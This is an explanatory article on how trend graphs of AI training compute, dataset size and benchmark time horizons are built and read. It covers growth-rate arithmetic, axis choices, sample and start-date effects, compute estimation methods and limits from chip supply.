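# Trend Graphs of Compute, Data and Capability as Evidence of How Fast AI Is Progressing

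## What a trend graph of AI progress shows

A trend graph of AI progress plots one quantity against time. The quantity may be the computation used to train each new model, the size of its dataset, its cost, its score on a test, or the length of task it can finish. Models are nearly always plotted by release date. Analysts draw a line through the points to estimate a growth rate, which people cite in arguments about AI safety, investment and jobs. Two well-known collections are Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that also keeps a database of over 3,500 models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where a Berkeley non-profit plots the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

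A trend graph of AI progress may show inputs, outputs or effects. Inputs are the computation, data and money that a developer uses to build a model. Outputs are what testers measure in the finished model, such as scores and task lengths. Effects are changes in the work that people get done with it. Claims that AI is advancing fast are usually about outputs or effects, but much of the evidence is about inputs, and inferring one from another needs further support. For example, a developer could use five times as much computation and get a barely better model, or a model's score could double without its users shipping more software. METR itself warns against inferring from long task lengths that AI can automate jobs. Its tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software work and have answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no such clear test of success.

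The usual unit for inputs is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training sets a model's internal numbers. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's GPT models first learn to predict the next word across a large body of internet text, and further training then steers them towards answers that human raters prefer. Training compute is the total FLOP that training takes, a number so large that people write it as a power of ten. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

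Analysts usually measure outputs with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so analysts who want a long series either combine many benchmarks into an index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or change the unit. METR uses the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that a time horizon, unlike the quantity in a Moore's law graph, is not a direct measurement of anything physical. It is an estimate from a statistical model, and a different statistical model gives a different estimate. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates and then plots them by date, so the method does not force the points into a rising line.

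### Growth rates and axes

Analysts state the same growth rate in several forms, and Epoch AI's dashboard lets the reader switch between them. Training compute for frontier language models (the largest at the time of their release) grows 5× a year, which is the same as doubling every 5.2 months or gaining 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A quantity that multiplies by g each year grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years, so it doubles when gᵗ = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln g years. For g = 5, the doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 5.2 months. The orders of magnitude gained per year are log₁₀ g, and log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7.

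The first three rows below are from Epoch AI. The last converts the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 |
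| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Time horizon | about 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 |

How fast a trend sounds depends partly on whether it is stated as a doubling time or a yearly growth factor. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a fall in doubling time from 7.2 months to 3.6 raises the yearly factor from 3.2 to 10, although it sounds like a doubling of speed. Some series have no doubling time. The best ECI score, for example, has risen linearly since late 2024, by about 14 points a year, on a scale whose zero is arbitrary.

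A hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and grows 5× a year takes the values 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 and 3,125. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. At 100 units per centimetre, the first four points lie within the bottom 1.25 cm, the fifth is at 6.25 cm and the last is at 31.25 cm. The line looks almost flat for three years and then shoots up. If the last year is removed and the rest is redrawn to fill the page, the line shoots up a year earlier. Wherever the series stops, its final year accounts for four fifths of the height. The growth rate is constant throughout, so the apparent take-off comes from the axis.

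On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal factors. If each factor of ten takes up 5 cm, the same six points sit at 0, 3.5, 7, 10.5, 14 and 17.5 cm, in a straight line. The line is straight because log(a·gᵗ) = log a + t·log g, so multiplying by g every year becomes adding log g every year, and log g is the line's slope. Some authors instead plot the logarithm itself on an ordinary axis. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* does this for training compute, so a step from 25 to 26 on its scale looks like a 4 per cent increase but is a tenfold one.

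Multiplying every point by the same number moves the line up or down without tilting it, so a graph can be unreliable about levels but reliable about growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant. An error that grew with the date would tilt the line. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have introduced such an error by timing stronger people on the harder tasks, but the public data cannot test this.

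Equal distances on the axis may not be equally hard to cover, either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why a straight line need not last

A straight line on a logarithmic axis shows that growth has been exponential so far. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a limit, is also very nearly exponential while it is far below that limit. If the invented series had a ceiling of 100,000, it would stand at 3,030 after five years instead of 3,125, a gap of less than a millimetre on the logarithmic drawing. After eight years it would stand at about 80,000 instead of 390,625. With ordinary measurement error, nobody could tell the two curves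 apart from the first six points alone.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's own data on the time horizons of 15 leading models. They found that the curve's bend, after which growth slows, was in June 2025, but acknowledged that the data alone cannot rule out either an S-curve or an exponential. They disagree with METR partly because the two fits weight errors differently. METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a given percentage error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the raw lengths, so the newest and longest horizons dominate the fit. METR objects that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

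Later measurements have contradicted this S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so horizons could at most have doubled from their fitted level of June 2025, but in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found them still doubling every few months. The logical point still holds, and Ge and colleagues also suggested how a trend could stay fairly straight for years and then stop. If capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, a new technology can drive growth as an old one flattens, and capability keeps rising until no new technology is found.

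### Choices made before anyone fits a line

A trend graph depends on which models are included. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers several subsets of one database: all models; notable models; frontier models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released; and large-scale models, which were trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. A model can count as notable because it advanced the state of the art, was very highly cited, had over a million monthly users or was historically important, and Epoch AI's staff can add others at their discretion. A high training cost also qualifies a model by itself, so the sample of notable models on a compute graph depends partly on compute.

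Different subsets of models can give quite different slopes. The trend across all models could even fall while the largest models grew, if developers released enough small ones. In 2024 Epoch AI found compute growing 4.1× a year among notable models, 5.3× among frontier models and 9.5× among notable language models, the last over a shorter period. Epoch AI attributes the 9.5× to language models starting small and catching up with the largest systems around 2020, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast the largest systems were growing.

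Many graphs show a running maximum, which at each date is the highest value so far. If successive models measure 1, 4, 3, 30, 12 and 20, the running maximum is 1, 4, 4, 30, 30, 30. This is useful for tracking the best model in existence. But the line can never fall, so an unusually high value keeps it up until another model exceeds that value, and overestimates stay on the graph while underestimates drop out. Using the top ten models at each date reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Epoch AI included two unusually large game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in its frontier sample, estimated growth after 2018 dropped from 4.2× a year to 3.3×. The frontier can also be too low because some models are never measured. METR skips some releases for lack of capacity, and if a skipped model was the best of its time, the graph understates the frontier until METR measures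 a model at least as good.

The growth rate estimated from a trend graph also depends on the start date. If a quantity measures 1 in 2020, 2 in 2021, 4 in 2022, 20 in 2023 and 100 in 2024, a least-squares line through the logarithms of all five points gives growth of 3.2× a year. Starting in 2021 gives 3.8×, and starting in 2022 gives 5×. Extending the slowest and fastest of these rates from the 2024 value gives forecasts for 2027 of about 3,200 and 12,500.

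METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much a measured trend can depend on its start date. The doubling time was 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days for models since 2023, and 88.6 days for models since 2024, which correspond to yearly growth factors of roughly 3.6, 6.9 and 17. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but an analyst who wanted an impressive number could also get one by starting late. The newer set of measurements has only 11 record-setting models, so a late start leaves few points to fit. One safeguard is to test whether a bent line fits better than a straight one and to require enough data on both sides of the bend. When Epoch AI tested its compute series, it excluded any break that left fewer than ten points on one side. Some series are much less sensitive to the start date. In a breakdown of frontier compute growth, Epoch AI got very similar results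 whether it began in 2017, 2018 or 2019.

Whoever draws the graph also chooses which date to give each model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public in March 2023. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders of the safety research group Redwood Research say that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), was kept secret for about ten months. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff had an early version from 24 February, and the company published the model's results on 7 April but decided against general release. An analyst could defend using either date, or could leave the model off a graph of public releases.

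If the delay before release were constant, plotting models by release date would shift the line later without changing its slope. The line would still lag behind companies' internal models, by a factor of about 2.6 if progress is 5× a year and the delay is seven months. A changing delay alters the slope. Suppose internal models improve 5× a year for four years while the delay shrinks from seven months to one. The public sees the same total gain in 42 months instead of 48, so the line rises 6.3× a year. Buck and Anders think that competition has shortened the delays, and that they could lengthen again if one company pulled far ahead.

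### The argument from trends

The case for rapid progress that people build on these graphs has four premises:

1. The inputs to AI, above all training compute, are growing fast.
2. More input produces more capability.
3. Tests show capability rising fast.
4. The trend will continue.

The conclusion is that AI will be far more capable within a few years. Epoch AI comes close to saying this on its dashboard. It writes that scale is the main factor in AI progress, that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance", and that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

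Graphs can directly support the claims about inputs and test results, subject to all the choices above, though graphs of the same few models overlap as evidence. They are weaker evidence for the causal claim, because any two quantities that rise for years make similar lines whether or not one drives the other. Testing that claim takes experiments that vary compute and hold everything else fixed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two thirds of the past decade's gains in language models, which would leave about a third to other causes.

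If compute drives capability, we have a reason to expect progress to continue beyond the shape of the curve itself. A forecast of compute is then some guide to capability, and compute is easier to forecast. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so sites under construction now give an idea of how much compute developers can use in 2028. Rising costs are the most obvious threat to the trend. Training costs are growing 3.5× a year, and at that rate they would be 150 times higher in four years. *International AI safety report 2026*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the international review of that name, says that between now and 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

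The argument often includes a further, unstated step. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing that graph on social media with the implication that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. This claim about effects needs a fifth premise, that what a model achieves in tests carries over to paid work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this premise, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google according to which AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from the benchmarks imply.

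## Estimates of training compute

The argument from trends starts with inputs, especially training compute. Some developers publish how much compute they used to train a model. For other models, outsiders estimate it from the model's size, its hardware or, if neither is known, its cost. These estimates nearly always exclude the experiments that came before the final training run.

### Counting operations and counting chips

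One method counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token it multiplies numbers by its parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, and adds up the results. That takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. Training compute is therefore roughly

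6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, only that fraction counts.

The rule is an approximation. *Estimation*, the part of Epoch AI's database documentation on these methods, calculates layer by layer that training the first transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The model had 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is over a third too high. This is mostly because the rule counts about 60 million parameters in look-up tables, which involve no arithmetic.

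The other method starts from the hardware:

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

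Large runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent, and within that range the estimate in the example varies only from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists reported rates from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. Missing details about the hardware can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported training the small medical model for a week on one chip but didn't give the numerical precision, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. So Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can.

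The two methods often agree closely when both can be used. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) applied both to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The estimate based on two graphics chips running for five or six days at an assumed 33 per cent of peak speed was 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor its hardware, both methods fail and the estimate rests on weaker evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and got a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the likely scale of other models. Epoch AI can also work backwards from test scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is public, then uses the curve to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores.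 These estimates can't serve as evidence that more compute produces higher scores, because they assume it. Epoch AI labels them so that analysts can exclude them.

The database grades each record by how far off its estimate might be. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" records, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. A model whose developer reports everything is graded "confident". GPT-4 is graded "speculative" because its figure depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. If training compute grows 5× a year, a factor of 31 is more than two years of growth, so a graph can't reliably rank two models from the same year whose compute is undisclosed.

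The slope is more reliable than the individual estimates. Growth of 5× a year for six years multiplies compute by 15,625. If the estimates at the start were right and those at the end were all three times too high, the true rate would be 4.2× a year. If those at the end were 31 times too high, the true rate would still be 2.8× a year.

### Compute studies from 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 analysis of 15 systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and it aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. In a later addendum, it reported that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012.

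*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers the training compute of 123 systems going back to 1952. Until about 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months (interval 4.3 to 9.0). A separate group of very large models from big companies appeared in late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These models used about a hundred times as much compute as the main trend, but their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1).

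The third era is the weakest part of the paper. It rests on 16 models, which Sevilla and colleagues first chose by intuition and then justified with a statistical threshold, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. But separating these models from ordinary ones explains why two earlier results seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI drew a trend line from ordinary systems in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large one, in 2017, so its growth estimate included the jump between the two groups. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov started from AlphaGo Zero, found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute, and argued that growth had stalled.

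| Study | Models | Period | Doubling time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Largest language models | 2020 onwards | 5.2 months | 5× |

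By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and summarized the trend as growth of 4–5× a year. It also checked whether this rate would have predicted the compute used for the largest later models. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and 5× gives 3 × 10²⁵, compared with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 itself. This test is easy to pass because the rates were partly based on the models they were meant to predict. Data from before GPT-3 alone would have given a growth rate of 3.2× a year for notable models or 6.9× for frontier ones, and a prediction for GPT-4 of anywhere from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range contains the estimate, but its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

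The current estimate is that the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. From the same starting point, six years of growth at 6× a year would lead to about 11 times as much compute as six years at 4×. The estimate covers only language models that were among the five largest when they came out, which is one reason it is higher than the 4.1× a year for notable models of every kind since 2010. Studies since 2022 agree that training compute has been growing several-fold a year, and their estimates differ mainly because they follow different groups of models over different periods.

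### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured all three for 63 frontier models released from 2018 on. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, chip speed 1.41× and run length 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up, more chips account for about 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The product of the three rates is 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.2× measured directly, because one or more of the figures are missing for many models.

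The length of training runs is the factor closest to a limit. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 1.4× a year (interval 1.3× to 1.5×) among the largest language models since 2020. Very long runs are wasteful because chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later can catch up.

A simple model shows how long a training run can usefully last. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and keeps the chips and methods it started with. Starting t years before that date gives t years of computing, but with chips and methods only e^(−gt) times as productive as those available on that date, where g is their combined rate of improvement. The useful work is proportional to t·e^(−gt), which is greatest at t = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35×, or 4.05× together. This makes g = ln 4.05 ≈ 1.4, so the best length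 is about 8.6 months.

That matches Epoch AI's central estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, the longest runs will reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval is August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already. The estimate depends heavily on how fast methods improve, because faster improvement makes long runs inadvisable sooner.

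If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to 5 / 1.4 ≈ 3.6×, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to about 6.5. After four years, compute would be about 160 times higher instead of 625. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. If chips kept getting 1.41× faster each year, the number used in the largest runs would have to grow about 3.5× a year to sustain 5× growth, compared with 2.5× while runs are still getting longer.

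Some independent evidence suggests that the data centres needed for this growth are being built. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3× a year. That is close to the 3.6× annual growth that training runs need from chips alone. But data centres also serve users, so a data centre's computing power is only an upper bound on the training run it could host by itself.

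### The world's chips and the laboratories' share

Training compute is one of several compute series, which grow at quite different rates. AI chip performance per dollar has risen by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, but unevenly. Epoch AI finds almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This rise is far too slow to explain the growth in training compute, most of which has come from higher spending.

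The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. The 2.5× rate is consistent with the 1.49× rate, since 2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7 and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Growth may have slowed further recently, but Epoch AI says this slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

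Chip sales have grown more slowly since 2023, but this doesn't mean that training has slowed, because every quarter's sales add to the stock of chips already running. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this stock has grown 3.3× a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth rate will gradually fall towards 2.5×, but the world will still have far more computing power every year.

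Training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while because each run uses only a small share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used 2022 design, were in operation at the end of 2025. The 100,000-chip run in the example above would use less than 1 per cent of them.

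Whole laboratories use a much larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Laboratory | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
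| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the 16 million. If new chips take two quarters to install instead of one, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five laboratories' share rises to roughly half. OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

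The largest laboratories can't increase their compute faster than the world's total forever. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip and power industries allow. Continuing at 4× a year would require worldwide capital spending on AI to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

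This is a better reason to doubt a long extrapolation of the 5× line than anything in the line's shape. It doesn't mean growth would stop suddenly, because even with flat spending the stock of chips would keep growing for years and the chips would keep improving.

### Undisclosed models and changing uses of compute

Training compute data are weakest for the most recent models. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable new base models had a compute figure, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In December 2026, Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database and found that about half had no figure, including many of the newest leading models. The models without figures are not a random sample, and their absence could bias the trend in either direction. The graph understates growth if the missing models are the largest, but overstates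 it if secretive laboratories have found ways to achieve more with less compute.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in which stage of training benefited most from extra compute. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, which covers all later training. From late 2024, reasoning models made more use of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that has the model attempt problems and strengthens whatever led to good answers.

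In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could once spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new post-training techniques, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but pressure from competitors left it no time to run the necessary experiments and gather the training data.

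Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and any further growth would raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and the estimates for 2026 fit that prediction. Our World in Data reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has the highest figure of any model in the database, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still below the earlier trend, in which each whole-number GPT generation used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend.

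Even before GPT-5, the most capable models were increasingly not the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The 5× trend describes the models with the most training compute, and some of those, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat the best rival models. This weakens the case for using the compute trend as a proxy for capability, because the leading models of those years got much better without a matching increase in the compute of their final training runs.

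Some of the missing compute went into work not included in the series. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion that year to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. The boundaries of a training run are also unclear. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, an analyst could include the large model's training in the small one's total or leave it out.

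Running models has become another big use of compute. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025. Reasoning models use extra compute for each answer, which can raise their performance without increasing training compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6×.

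There is therefore little evidence that the largest runs are still growing 5× a year. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the rate "since 2020" mostly describes the first five of those years. The largest run it had previously recorded was for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra came 14 months later and used 1.9 times as much compute, compared with the 6.5 times implied by the trend. Two points are too few to show a slowdown, especially with so many recent models missing. The newer figure may also be imprecise. If it is only as reliable as the one for GPT-4, the true value could be anywhere between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

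*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of the few recent statements about training compute from an AI laboratory. Anthropic says that most of its frontier models use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and that many use considerably less. A reply to the post points out that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Still, 10²⁶ FLOP is low for 2026. xAI's Grok-3 had passed it by February 2025, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either that estimate was too high or Anthropic has since been building better models with less compute.

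Outsiders can track the laboratories' spending more easily than the compute used to train any one model. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Each dollar also buys more compute every year, so the laboratories' total compute is growing faster than their spending.

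## Dataset size and training efficiency

Training compute depends partly on how much data a model is trained on, and analysts also plot dataset size separately. They usually measure language datasets in tokens, each equal to about 0.8 words in large samples of English. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts images for vision systems and timesteps for game-playing systems, so its graph allows comparisons only within a domain.

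### What a dataset-size graph counts

These graphs show the number of distinct data points in a dataset. Training can process more tokens than that by repeating data, or fewer by using only part of it. Epoch AI lists 1.9 billion data points for the first transformer, whose training processed 7.5 billion tokens, so it went through the data about four times. GPT-3's dataset had 370 billion tokens, but its 175 billion parameters and its training compute imply that training processed only about 300 billion of them. Using dataset size in the compute formula would therefore underestimate the transformer's compute by a factor of about four and overestimate GPT-3's by about a quarter.

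Filtering makes a bigger difference. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, and developers discard most of what they take. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; later updated with data to 2024) estimates that only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text is useful for training.

These are some of Epoch AI's figures for language models:

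| Model | Released | Dataset (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 11 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 370 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

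Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7× a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 2.4× (interval 1.9× to 3.0×) from about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. The largest disclosed datasets of recent years fit the lower rate better. They grew 2.5× a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3. At 3.7× a year, they would have reached about 230 trillion tokens by April 2025. Measured to Qwen3 from Google's mT5, whose dataset had 1 trillion tokens in October 2020, growth was only 2.2× a year.

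Epoch AI lists one larger dataset, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That figure is doubtful, because the figure for the smaller model released with it is 23 trillion. Developers of the leading closed models rarely disclose their datasets, so most of the recent models in the series have downloadable weights.

### Why dataset size follows compute

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the best results come from increasing parameters and tokens in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is then tokens / 20, and the formula for training compute becomes

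compute = 6 × (tokens / 20) × tokens,

which gives tokens = √(20 × compute / 6). Tokens grow as the square root of compute, so if compute grows 5× a year, tokens grow √5 ≈ 2.2×.

That is close to the observed growth in the largest datasets, so citing both graphs as separate evidence of rapid progress counts much of the same growth twice. The graphs also share data, because analysts often calculate compute from tokens and sometimes tokens from compute. Villalobos and colleagues, for example, inferred about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from a compute estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's table lists 4.9 trillion for GPT-4.

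The formula fits individual models only loosely. It gives 11 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16 trillion, and 4 trillion for Qwen3-235B, which was trained on 36 trillion. Many developers "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Qwen3 also uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the same compute can process more tokens. A general shift towards overtraining would make datasets grow faster than the square root of compute. This may help explain Epoch AI's estimate that datasets grow 3.7× a year, which would otherwise require compute to grow nearly 14× a year.

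### The stock of human text

The amount of text people have written limits how large a dataset of human writing can get. To estimate how much public text exists, Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and the average amount of text on a page, about 7,000 bytes. They assumed roughly 4 bytes per token, and their simulations gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

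They then removed low-quality text from the count and allowed for repetition, since a model learns more from reading the same text several times than from reading it once. They capped the gain from repetition at 5 times, where earlier experiments had suggested a maximum of between 3 and 15. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and applying a threefold gain from repetition gives 306 trillion. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2024) gives the stock as around 300 trillion tokens. This well-known figure therefore estimates how much useful training the public web could support, and the amount of distinct, good-quality text on the web is much smaller.

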